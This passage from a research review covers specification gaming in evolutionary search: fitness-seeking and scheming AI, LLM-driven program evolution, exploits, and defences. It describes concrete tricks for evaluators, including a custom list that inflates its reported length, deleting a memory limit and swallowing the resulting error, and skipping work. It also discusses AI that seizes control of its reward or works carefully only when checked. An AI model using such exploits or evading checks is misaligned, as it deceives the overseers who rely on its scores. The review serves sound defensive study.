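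In a simplified case, shutting down leads to one outcome and staying active makes nine others available, none of which occurred in training. If the agent's goal gives each outcome an independent random value, shutdown has the highest value one time in ten. The weak point of this argument is its assumption about how training determines the agent's goal. If training tends to produce simple goals or ones close to what the designer intended, the odds could be very different.

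### The argument from human evolution

Some writers on AI safety cite humans as evidence that this gap can be large. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success at passing on copies of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives that carry the same genes. Yet people don't make this their goal, and many use contraception. By analogy, training an AI system hard on some objective, even a well-specified one, need not produce a system that pursues that objective.

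Critics first dispute that evolution was optimising for fitness. A breeder who keeps only pale moths is selecting for paleness, and the moths' fitness only measures how strong that selection is. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Factory soot gave dark moths an advantage in English cities, but pale moths regained it when the air became cleaner. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote spread while others are vulnerable, but once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy. An AI developer can keep the training objective the same throughout, so critics expect a closer match between the objective and what the system learns.

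They also dispute that people have departed so far from what evolution favoured. Selection gave humans several separate desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, and most people still act on all of these. Limiting family size is much older than modern contraception. Children are more of a burden to foragers than to farmers, who can use them as workers, and foragers have had smaller families. On this view, the same inherited preferences have adjusted to new conditions, which is mildly encouraging for AI.

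Defenders accept that "evolution optimised for fitness" is shorthand, but think the argument holds without it. It requires only that selection produced drives that had certain effects, and that the same drives have different effects when the world changes. Some drives, such as hunger, are closely tied to particular actions. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave the method open, so an intelligent agent can act on them in ways that never occurred while the drives were evolving, as people did when they eradicated smallpox.

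The critics reply that people from the distant past would have understood why anyone wanted to end a disease. They agree that behaviour in new conditions may depart from the objective by some unknown amount, but see no reason to expect a catastrophic departure by default. Some defenders respond that their argument only ever needed the weaker claim, which the critics accept.

The experiments with evolved rewards support the weaker claim and undercut one of the objections. Singh and colleagues kept the fitness function fixed throughout, and the best internal reward still differed from it, so a constant objective is not enough to make the two match. But the analogy with AI training is loose, because developers usually write the reward themselves and training adjusts the system's behaviour directly. The experiments also provide little evidence about the size of the gap in a system that can reason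 about its own training, whereas early humans could not reason about their genes.

### AI systems that pursue being selected

An AI system that understands how it is trained might also make being selected its goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of motivation that would lead to nearly the highest possible scores in training. "Fitness-seekers" want to be selected, or want something closely linked to selection, such as reward. "Schemers" want to be selected because it would help them achieve some other goal later. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to score well.

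Since all three behave about equally well in training, scores alone cannot determine which one develops. Redwood Research argues that a single goal that applies to every task is simple, and that training may reinforce it more often than a collection of special cases. A schemer also needs extra reasoning to check whether playing along still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, that reasoning doesn't change its behaviour and might fade away. One objection is that "do well on evaluations" gives little guidance on what to do in a particular task, so it may be no easier to learn than the collection of special cases.

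Fitness-seekers can differ in what exactly they pursue. One might want the highest total reward for the current episode, the stretch of work over which its actions share a reward. Another might care only about the "return" used to reinforce each single action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 a step later. Waiting gives a return of only 0.75, so an agent that pursues return takes the 1, while an agent that pursues total reward waits. If training gives one undiscounted reward at the end, as is common for language models, the two agents act identically and selection cannot favour either one.

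A third kind of system would want to be deployed enough to give up reward for it, and Redwood Research thinks this kind is harder to detect. For example, developers could truthfully offer a system full control over its own training in an isolated environment. In theory, a system that pursued immediate reward would set its reward to the maximum even if that meant it wouldn't be deployed, while one that wanted to be deployed would behave well. If developers then retrained or discarded the systems that failed, they might favour those that had learned to pass. Ofria's digital organisms did something similar when they stopped replicating during his test.

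Opinions differ on which kind of reward-seeking system is most likely. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders and Alex think reinforcement learning favours systems that pursue reward only within the current episode. They consider it moderately likely that a system will instead pursue reward beyond the episode and act in training to protect that goal from change.

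A follow-up essay, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that current systems increasingly resemble fitness-seekers. They hard-code answers to known test cases, train on test data and play down problems in their work. But a collection of bad habits would produce the same behaviour, and the earlier essay distinguishes a rote habit of hard-coding answers from fitness-seeking. More cheating of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A more informative test would be whether a system looks for new ways to raise its score when someone changes how the score works.

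Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to be safer than schemers in some ways. Many could be satisfied with few resources, and one that cares only about its own reward has little reason to help another. Redwood also lists several dangers, though it stresses that much of its analysis is speculative. Fitness-seekers might work carefully only where somebody could check, which would be a particular problem in safety research. Their motives might shift during long use, or outsiders might manipulate them by offering what they want. A sufficiently capable one might even seize control of whatever determines its reward, because that would be the most reliable way to secure that reward.

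## Evolving programs and agents with language models

The capture-the-flag programs of Li and colleagues came from a newer kind of evolutionary search, in which a large language model mutates the programs. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which can rework much larger programs than the earlier FunSearch, which evolved single functions. AlphaEvolve is proprietary, so many outside researchers use open-source systems such as ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and OpenEvolve, which reproduces AlphaEvolve's main design.

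### The loop

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things an AlphaEvolve user supplies: a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores for any program. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function.

A common test problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The starting program might arrange the circles in a plain grid. In each round, the system picks a parent program from its archive and prompts the language model with the problem description, the parent's code and usually a few other good programs. The model returns a changed version of the parent. The evaluator runs it and adds up the radii, and the new program joins the archive with that sum as its score. Programs with high scores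 are more likely to become parents.

AlphaEvolve keeps its archive varied with MAP-Elites and with islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Nobody can read them all, so the user depends heavily on the score.

### Advice in the prompt

Designers can put hints in the prompt instead of the fitness function, as Li and colleagues did with their tactical advice.

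Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried this on ten problems from computer systems research, using OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, usually for 100 rounds. One task was to spread the parts of a large AI model, called experts, over many processors so that each processor had about the same amount of work. With a general prompt, the search stalled after 12 rounds. A hint about proportional allocation led it to Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states, and the score rose by 28 per cent.

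On another task, ordering database transactions to avoid conflicts, a hint about handling the transactions in batches led to worse designs. Without the hint, OpenEvolve found a policy 30 per cent faster. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting without hints and adding them only if the search stalls.

The prompt can also include feedback on where the parent did badly. Cheng and colleagues compared three levels of feedback on a task that involved renting cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any moment. Reporting only the total cost led to savings of 7.7 per cent, a full breakdown of every scenario to 10.2 per cent, and the five worst scenarios to 13.0 per cent. They think that too much detail encourages programs that fit the test scenarios too closely.

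Even with advice, the search needs a score that separates good failures from bad ones. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to slice all the edges of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found the obvious number of cuts, but nothing then indicated which changes brought it closer to using fewer. The AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit for using fewer cuts and slicing nearly all the edges. The mathematician objected that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, which again raises the danger of deception. They discussed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

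### Exploits that take several changes at once

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months and studied their interviews, messages and logs. The participants created more than 2,300 experiments in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and the work led to several published papers. Specification gaming, which the researchers call reward hacking, was a frequent problem. In one participant's experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its length.

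Python lets a program define its own type of list and set what the length function returns for it. Suppose a user wants as many points as possible with no three in a straight line. The evaluator checks all the points in the list it receives, then uses the list's length as the score. A program could return ten valid points in a custom list that has a reported length of one million. The points would pass the check, and the program would score one million.

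In this example, the evaluation function relies on an object that the program made, even though the program does not alter the function itself. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would close the loophole.

Random changes to code would almost never produce a custom list, because it takes several lines that are useless separately. A language model can write one in a single step, since its training data contains many examples.

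Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit that required two matching changes. The task was to place AI models on processors without exceeding their memory. A program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. That alone would have caused an error when the code looked for the variable, but the program also caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. With random mutation, both changes would have had to appear together, or one would have had to survive while useless or harmful until the other appeared.

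Other exploits left out part of the work, as GenProg's empty list did. In a task about spreading experts over processors, a program balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of each expert. In a task about sending data between cloud providers, a program cut the cost by 90 per cent by not sending some of the data.

### How an exploit takes over a population

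An exploit can damage a search more than a wrong answer would, because its high score gets it selected as a parent. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used five islands of up to five programs each. Their system chose parents from the top fifth of an island 70 per cent of the time. On a full island the top fifth is a single program, so an exploit with an unbeatable score would be the parent of about 70 per cent of that island's new candidates. The system also copied each island's best programs to its neighbours after every 50 candidates.

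In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 logged runs, 120 of them on the task of ordering 300 database transactions. One program scored five times as much as the baseline by scheduling only three of the transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the same score as that program.

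Only 3 of the 120 runs (2.5 per cent) ended with such a program as the winner. But researchers often repeat a search and keep the best result. If each run has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending with an exploit, the chance that at least one of 40 runs does so is 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64 per cent. Researchers would then keep the exploit, because it scores far higher than any legitimate program.

### Overfitting and fine-tuning

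A program can also score well without any trick, by suiting the particular test cases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in EvoTrace, a collection of 121 evolutionary runs covering four systems, five language models and 16 tasks (six mathematical and ten from programming contests).

The contest tasks have public test cases, which guided evolution, and private ones, which the contest uses for its final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 combinations of a run and a problem and rescored the best programs on the private cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its rating on the private tests by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. If the 30 combinations were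 spread evenly, each system had only seven or eight, so 30 per cent would be two or three problems, which is enough to show that overfitting happens but too few to rank the systems.

A rising score may not mean that the search is finding new algorithms either. Another language model sorted every edit in EvoTrace into nine types, and it agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200. The most common type was changing a number, such as a step size or a threshold. Changes to a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about one and a half times as high. Adding an outside software library appeared to help even more, but this was the one type on which the model and the human labels agreed poorly.

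Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from midway through runs on mathematical tasks and adjusted only their numbers, using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose each new setting. With 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 13 of 15 comparisons, it matched or beat the best score evolution had reached by the end of the run. Much of the late progress on these tasks could therefore have come from ordinary tuning.

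The model also repeated some earlier work. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines it added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. Scoring only the result does not penalize this repetition, as long as the program still works.

### Checking the setup and limiting the edits

AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique agent, a language model that reads the problem description, starting program and evaluation function before the run begins. The agent's prompt describes exploits the team has seen before, and the agent warns the user if the new setup appears to allow them. The user can also run the setup once in a closed-off test environment, or sandbox, before starting a full search.

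Participants found the critique agent helpful, but exploits were still common during the search. Bäuerle and colleagues say their evidence for tools like this is limited, and they did not compare matched experiments with and without the agent. The agent's task is also difficult because it has to predict exploits that no program has written yet. Participants often started a short run, watched for suspicious progress, corrected the evaluation function and started again.

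With limited edits, the designer marks part of the program as open to evolution, and the language model proposes changes only to that part. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite the whole file. The program that deleted the memory limit and the one that left data unsent both came from full rewrites. With limited edits, the designer could have kept the memory limit outside the open part.

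These cases show how full rewrites create opportunities for exploits, but not how much limited edits reduce the overall rate. Limited edits can't stop an exploit in the program's output, such as the custom list, because it requires no change to protected code. They also make it harder to change a program's structure, so Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites later if the search needs more variety.

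### A second agent that inspects candidates

Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a system that looks for exploits during the search. In Vesper, the language model works as a coding agent that can read files, run tests and correct its mistakes before it submits a program. A second agent reads each submitted program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

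They tested Vesper on the problem of 26 circles, with two runs per condition and 40 million tokens per run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In the runs reported below, the agents could not consult a database of earlier attempts. The candidate counts and the shares flagged are averages, and the scores are the best from either run.

| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
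|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | — | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 110 | — | 2.63586 |

The inspector flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's programs when that model could consult the database, and none of the weaker model's programs in either condition. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from only two models on one task. The weaker model also served as the inspector, and they do not report how often it was wrong.

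Without inspection, the stronger model's runs produced scores above 10 billion. Geometry rules out anything close to that. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area of 1, so their squared radii add up to at most 1/π. The square of the sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares, which gives

sum of radii ≤ √(26 ÷ π) ≈ 2.88

For the runs without inspection, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best one. No valid packing can score that high, so this rule never rejects one. In the inspected runs, no accepted score was above 2.636, so the inspector evidently caught every exploit with an impossible score. The rule would have caught those too, with almost no computation. An inspector adds more where no such limit exists, or where an exploit has a believable score such as 2.7.

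The paper states that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but its table shows no gain in the best valid score. Inspected and uninspected runs tied without the database, and the inspected runs scored slightly lower with it, at 2.63110 against 2.63599. Inspection used tokens, so those runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates. In the uninspected runs, candidates with impossible scores presumably remained available as parents, yet those runs still found excellent packings. They may have done so before the exploits appeared, or on islands the exploits had not reached.

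### The inspector as part of the specification

Barring a program from becoming a parent has the same effect as giving it a fitness of zero. The inspector's judgement is therefore part of the fitness function, even though it isn't written as a formula. This judgement is closer to a hand-designed term than to an outcome measure, because the inspector looks at how a program gets its result.

Ishibashi and colleagues give hard-coded answers as an example of an exploit. A program that simply returns someone else's published coordinates for 26 circles is worthless if the user wants a new packing algorithm, but it is a sensible starting point if the user wants the best arrangement of circles. The inspector needs instructions that settle such cases, and like any other specification, those instructions can be wrong or incomplete.

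Even an inspector that makes few mistakes may not be enough. In the runs with the database, the inspector flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If it missed one exploit in 20, about five would get through in each run, and a single one with an inflated score could dominate an island. Its offspring would probably contain the same trick, which the inspector has already failed to recognise. Over a long search, selection would favour exploits that the inspector misses. Harris describes the same pressure in his model of AI systems that improve their chances by deceiving human evaluators.

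### Results that a computer can check

Outcome scores work best when the evaluator can check the whole result. To score a packing of 26 circles in a square, it can check all 325 pairs for overlap, confirm that each circle lies inside the square, and add up the radii itself. These checks don't depend on how the program found the arrangement. The designer still has to decide how large an overlap to accept as a rounding error.

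Two of the five tasks that Oved and colleagues studied had evaluators of this kind: circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, in which points are placed inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In 120 runs on each task, no winning program was an exploit. On the task of placing AI models on processors, the highest-scoring program failed a direct check in 22 of 120 runs, in some cases because it answered only 2 per cent of requests. The logs recorded this figure, so the researchers could exclude those programs.

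Yet Vesper's impossible scores also came from a circle-packing problem. An important difference may be that its agents worked in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code, which left the scoring open to interference even though the result was easy to check in principle. No impossible scores appeared when Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve on the same problem with the same models, which could only return programs and had no access to files.

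Computer performance is also fairly easy to measure, and Cheng and colleagues report some clear gains. For the task of spreading experts over processors, ShinkaEvolve found a program that balanced the load as well as an AI company's unpublished version but ran in 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5. It replaced a slow loop with a zigzag pattern that the computer could calculate all at once. For sending data between clouds, none of the systems improved on the best published method. The researchers also had trouble deciding how much weight to give balance and speed, because measuring both doesn't determine how to combine them.

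In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent, evolving Python programs to land a simulated spacecraft. They scored each program on its average reward over ten attempts. The reward gave points for landing and deducted points for crashing and using fuel, so it combined the outcome with a preference about how to land. They compared the best program with a neural network trained by PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on about the same amount of simulated experience.

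| Controller | Average reward | Attempts with a reward of at least 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved program, 59 lines | 144 | 70% |
| Neural network trained by PPO | 214 | 60% |

The evolved program met the success standard more often, but had a lower average score because its failures were worse. Which controller is better depends on whether the user cares more about getting good landings or avoiding very bad ones. If the success rates also come from ten attempts, the difference is a single landing. The program's clearest advantage is that an engineer can read all 59 lines and see, for example, at what speed it brakes.

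Feedback again made a large difference. One method gave the language model hints about the task and information on how earlier landings had failed. In shorter searches, with about 45 requests to the model, this method succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 and 16 per cent for two methods that provided less information.

### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

A language model can write a reasonable program without parent programs to work from, so some of these successes may owe little to evolution. Oved and colleagues tested this by asking a model for 8,000 separate programs per task, each from the task description alone, and comparing the best of them with the results of evolution.

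Earlier comparisons usually gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. But a prompt for evolution contains the parent and other earlier programs, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independently sampled one. With the same number of tokens, sampling produces about six times as many programs. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's at an equal number of tokens, after removing exploits. Each range covers three evolutionary systems.

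| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | — |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | — |
| Sending data between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | — | 1.53–1.59 |
| Ordering transactions | 1.02–1.04 | — | 1.15–1.25 |
| Placing AI models on processors | 1.00 | — | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage over sampling was at most 5 per cent in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including one where it did slightly worse. The Heilbronn problem was the exception, apparently because improving an already good program continues to produce gains there. With Gemini, evolution had a much larger advantage on the other tasks, so the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the problem. The GPT-5 mini figures probably understate evolution's advantage, because sampling had nearly stopped improving when the comparison ended,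 while evolution was still improving.

Evolution uses the score throughout the run to choose parents, whereas independent sampling uses it only at the end to pick a winner. An exploit can still win under independent sampling, but it has no offspring, so a researcher who finds it can discard it and move on to the next program. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, a researcher who did this would have found the same exploit in the next 68 programs.

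## Ways to make a fitness score harder to exploit

Researchers made most of the repairs described so far after noticing an exploit. They can also take precautions before a run begins, but each precaution prevents only some of the mismatches between the score and what the researchers intended. For example, testing agents in more arenas or over more trials would not have corrected Krcah's first definition of a jump, because a tall tower is just as tall in all of them.

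### Varied training conditions

Varying the environment helps when the tests are incomplete. In the labyrinth experiments by Wales and colleagues, for instance, robots learned to steer by their sensors only when the bends had different angles.

The environment can also replace a term in the formula. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey wanted a simulated Khepera robot to cover as much of an arena as possible without hitting anything. They started from the navigation function, which rewards speed, straightness and clearance, but removed the clearance term and put four cylinders in an arena 50 centimetres square. A robot can't drive fast and straight for long there unless it avoids obstacles.

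They also changed the formula's penalty for turning, because they wanted robots that could turn both ways. They added up the differences between wheel speeds over the whole trial, so left turns cancelled out right turns and only a bias to one side lowered the score. This worked less well. Of the 15 evolved controllers, they classed two as turning both ways, five as wall-followers and eight as turning or looping in one direction, perhaps because those eight gained more from speed than they lost through the penalty.

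Varying the test conditions makes scores harder to compare, since a robot may win only because its arena was easier. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017) reports the best performance when conditions varied moderately, both within each evaluation and between generations. The best number of conditions per evaluation was small, especially if the conditions also changed between generations. A designer can therefore introduce much of the variation between generations instead of testing every robot in dozens of arenas.

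### Noise in the simulator

Adding noise, or random errors, to the simulated sensors and motors guards against a simulated world that is too perfect. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much to add. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp, using no noise, the amount they had measured on a real Khepera robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each combination and copied the resulting controllers to the real robot. They then scored, out of 10, how good the behaviour was in simulation and how closely the real robot matched it.

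| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise had the best score in every column, but each score is an average of the experimenters' own judgements of five controllers, so a gap as small as 6.8 to 6.4 means little.

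One controller evolved in simulation without noise learned to turn by exactly 90 degrees each time, which kept it circling the simulated room for ever. The real robot never turned by the same angle twice, so it drifted off this circuit and hit objects on the side where the controller ignored its sensors.

With the simulation's noise doubled, one controller evolved to depend on it. The controller used one light sensor on each side of the robot, and when the robot faced the lamp, neither sensor received quite enough light to drive it forward. In simulation, the noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

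Adding extra noise to a simulation as a precaution can create a new loophole. Designers have to measure the real robot first to get the amount right.

### Minimal simulations

The light-seeking controller could depend on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator should change from one trial to the next. In his method, the designer roughly models the few interactions between robot and world that the task requires, and randomises everything else in the simulator between trials. A controller that relies on the randomised features will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it will lose to one that ignores them. The designer also varies the modelled interactions slightly, so that controllers evolve to tolerate errors in the model.

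Jakobi tried this on a T-shaped maze. As a Khepera robot drove up the stem, a light shone on it from one side, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side. His simulator had about 300 lines of code and didn't model the junction. It moved the robot down a plain corridor, then rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of another corridor.

The simulation had a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze would have an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others, and at random in the rest. He also varied the robot's starting direction, the length of the first corridor and its lit section, and the width of both corridors, from 13 to 23 centimetres.

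Each controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials. Evolution took about four hours on a computer, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi tested one evolved controller 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it turned the right way every time. One maze was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any corridor in the simulation.

A harder test used a robot with a camera, which had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. Flickering lamps hung over the arena, and controllers evolved earlier on the real robot failed completely under them. Jakobi's simulator guaranteed only that the shapes looked brighter than the walls. The floor and ceiling could have any brightness, and the exact values changed from trial to trial. The evolved controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials with the lamps flickering.

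Jakobi had also replaced the type of neural network that the earlier experimenters used, so his results can't be credited to the simulator alone. He changed it because the old type repeatedly failed to evolve in his simulation. This illustrates a drawback of the method, which is that with so much randomness, evolution may be unable to find a controller that works reliably. A minimal simulation also prevents evolution from using helpful features of the real world that nobody thought to model.

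Floreano and Urzelai object that noise and varied environments help only against changes the designer foresaw. This objection applies less strongly to Jakobi's method. A designer using it doesn't have to predict what will change in the real world, but does have to find every feature of the simulator that may not exist there. Jakobi admits that these features can be hard to spot.

Randomising a feature also fails if all its versions share the same fault. If Sims had varied the length of the time step in his simulator from trial to trial, twitching would still have raised the score on every trial, so selection would have kept it. In the earlier example of a vibrating weight, numerical error multiplied the energy by 2.7 over 100 steps. With steps half as long, the error would still multiply it by about 1.65 over the same simulated time.

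### Tests on the real robot

Testing on the real robot exposes errors in the simulator without anyone having to guess them. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey describe a project by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi in which controllers evolved in simulation worked badly on a real Khepera, but worked well after a few more generations on the robot itself. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* suggests that a hybrid approach to evolution may offer the best compromise between speed and accuracy, but warns that it reduces the mismatch without removing it.

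The main drawback of using a real robot is the time it takes. At the pace of Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment, 200 generations on a real robot take 130 hours. Testing only the best controller of every tenth generation takes less than two hours in total, with ten 24-second trials per controller and five seconds between trials to reposition the robot. If the real scores stop rising while the simulated ones keep rising, the designer can stop the run and correct the simulator.

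Some controllers are too dangerous to test on real hardware, such as Feldt's programs for braking aircraft. Real tests can also be too narrow, as Thompson found when his circuit worked only on one chip at one temperature. Floreano and Urzelai cite later work in which Thompson evaluated candidates in several different environments. This makes tests on real hardware more varied but requires more equipment and trials.

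### Repeating the evaluation

Repetition helps against faults that show up only some of the time. If a fault appears in half of all trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it stays hidden through five of them is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Rarer faults need many more trials:

| How often the fault appears | Chance that five trials miss it | Trials needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
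| 1 trial in 2 | 3% | 5 |
| 1 trial in 10 | 59% | 29 |
| 1 trial in 100 | 95% | 299 |

In a larger population, a fault is more likely to go undetected in at least one robot. If 100 robots all have a fault that appears in half of trials, about three of them will get through five trials without showing it. Those three will rank above the other 97 by luck, but their offspring will have the same chance of showing the fault in each trial.

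Some of Ofria's digital organisms got past his test by performing their tasks only half the time. Five independent tests would have caught about 97 per cent of them. But an organism that performed the tasks a tenth of the time would have passed all five in 59 per cent of cases, so selection might have favoured organisms that performed the tasks less often.

Repeating trials doesn't make a fitness score harder to exploit if every trial has the same loophole. For example, the learning agents that alternated between eating and refusing would have passed any number of trials in which food and poison alternated.

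The ranking of robots also depends on how the designer combines their trial scores. A robot that scores 1 in four trials and crashes in the fifth, scoring 0, averages 0.8, which beats a robot that scores 0.75 every time. Using the lowest score instead reverses the ranking, but then a single unlucky trial can eliminate a good robot.

More trials also make the score more precise, but halving the random error of an average takes four times as many trials, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) gives an illustration in which the average of five trials differed from the expected fitness by 0.036 and the average of ten differed by 0.021.

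Repeated trials take a long time on a real robot. One hundred generations of Floreano and Mondada's experiment took 65 hours with one trial per robot, so five trials each would have taken nearly two weeks. The extra precision may not be worth the extra time. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* argues that if conditions change between generations, selection favours robust controllers even with few trials each, because a lineage has to succeed under many conditions to survive.

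### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses cases that play no part in selection, such as the unfamiliar opponents in the capture-the-flag experiment or the private cases in programming contests. It shows whether agents have adapted too closely to their training cases, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. Holding cases back also leaves fewer to guide evolution.

If the held-out cases run on the same simulator as the training cases, any fault in that simulator affects both. Feldt's braking programs would also have earned perfect scores on new aircraft if the same simulator had calculated the forces.

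Held-out cases also lose their value if the designer uses them to choose between agents. Suppose 20 controllers each succeed half the time, and the designer gives each one 20 held-out trials and keeps the best. The winner will typically succeed in about 70 per cent of its trials by luck alone. The designer needs fresh cases to estimate the winner's true success rate.

Regularly replacing the tests may not be enough either. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of imaginary AI models, each consisting of a set of beliefs. Every belief had a test score and a separate true value, and models with higher test scores left more copies. When beliefs could mutate, stronger selection raised the average test score to 0.96, while the average true value fell from −0.058 to −0.083.

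In another set of runs, Eicher rewrote the test to target common harmful beliefs. This change alone lowered the true value, but the true value rose when the simulation also included mutation and an evaluator that got better at telling good beliefs from bad. The simulation contained no real AI models, and its results depend on the assumed relationship between test score and value. It illustrates how selecting models by test score could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

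### Keeping honest agents in the population

None of these precautions stops an agent from interfering with its own score. In 2023, researchers tested whether quality diversity, which keeps the best agent found for each of many kinds of behaviour, could at least preserve some agents that don't interfere. They used two gridworlds (simple games played on a grid of squares) that DeepMind had designed for AI safety research. Each game lasted 100 steps, and an agent's fitness was its total reward.

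In the rocks and diamonds game, the agent earned a point for every step that a diamond spent in a goal area and lost a point for every step that a rock spent there. Visiting one special square reversed the value of diamonds, and visiting another reversed the value of rocks. An agent that visited the rock square and then pushed the diamond and all three rocks into the goal would earn 4 points per step instead of 1.

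In the tomato game, the agent was supposed to water dry plants by walking over them. At each step, every watered plant had a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent earned reward for every plant that appeared to be watered. One square made all the plants look watered, so an agent could earn the full reward by walking there and staying.

The researchers also calculated a safety score, which measured how well each agent did at the intended task, but they didn't use it to guide the search. They compared four algorithms: NEAT, which selected on fitness alone; novelty search; and two quality diversity methods, MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition. Each algorithm ran ten times per game and setting, with a million evaluations per run.

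Every method except NEAT needs a description of behaviour, and the researchers tried two kinds. Depending on the task, the task-specific description recorded either where the rocks and diamond ended up or how many plants the agent had watered and how many squares it had visited. The generic description recorded only the agent's 100 moves or, for MAP-Elites, how often it moved in each direction.

| Algorithm | Description of behaviour | Rocks and diamonds | Tomatoes |
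|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | None | No safe high scorer in any run | No agent attempted the task as intended |
| Novelty search | Task-specific | Intended solution in all ten runs | Some agents attempted the task |
| Both quality diversity methods | Task-specific | Intended solution in all ten runs | Some agents close to human performance |
| Novelty search | Generic | Failed | Failed |
| Both quality diversity methods | Generic | Intended solution in many runs | Failed |

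NEAT failed because tampering scored higher than legitimate play, so selection on fitness eliminated the agents that played legitimately. NEAT maintains a variety of neural networks, but this doesn't guarantee a variety of behaviours, because very different networks can produce the same behaviour.

The generic description failed in the tomato game for a similar reason. Agents could reach the tampering square by many routes, and the algorithm treated each route as a different behaviour. Under novelty search with local competition, every agent in the final populations tampered. In the rocks game, tampering profitably took more skill than pushing the diamond into the goal, so easy exploits did not displace the intended solution.

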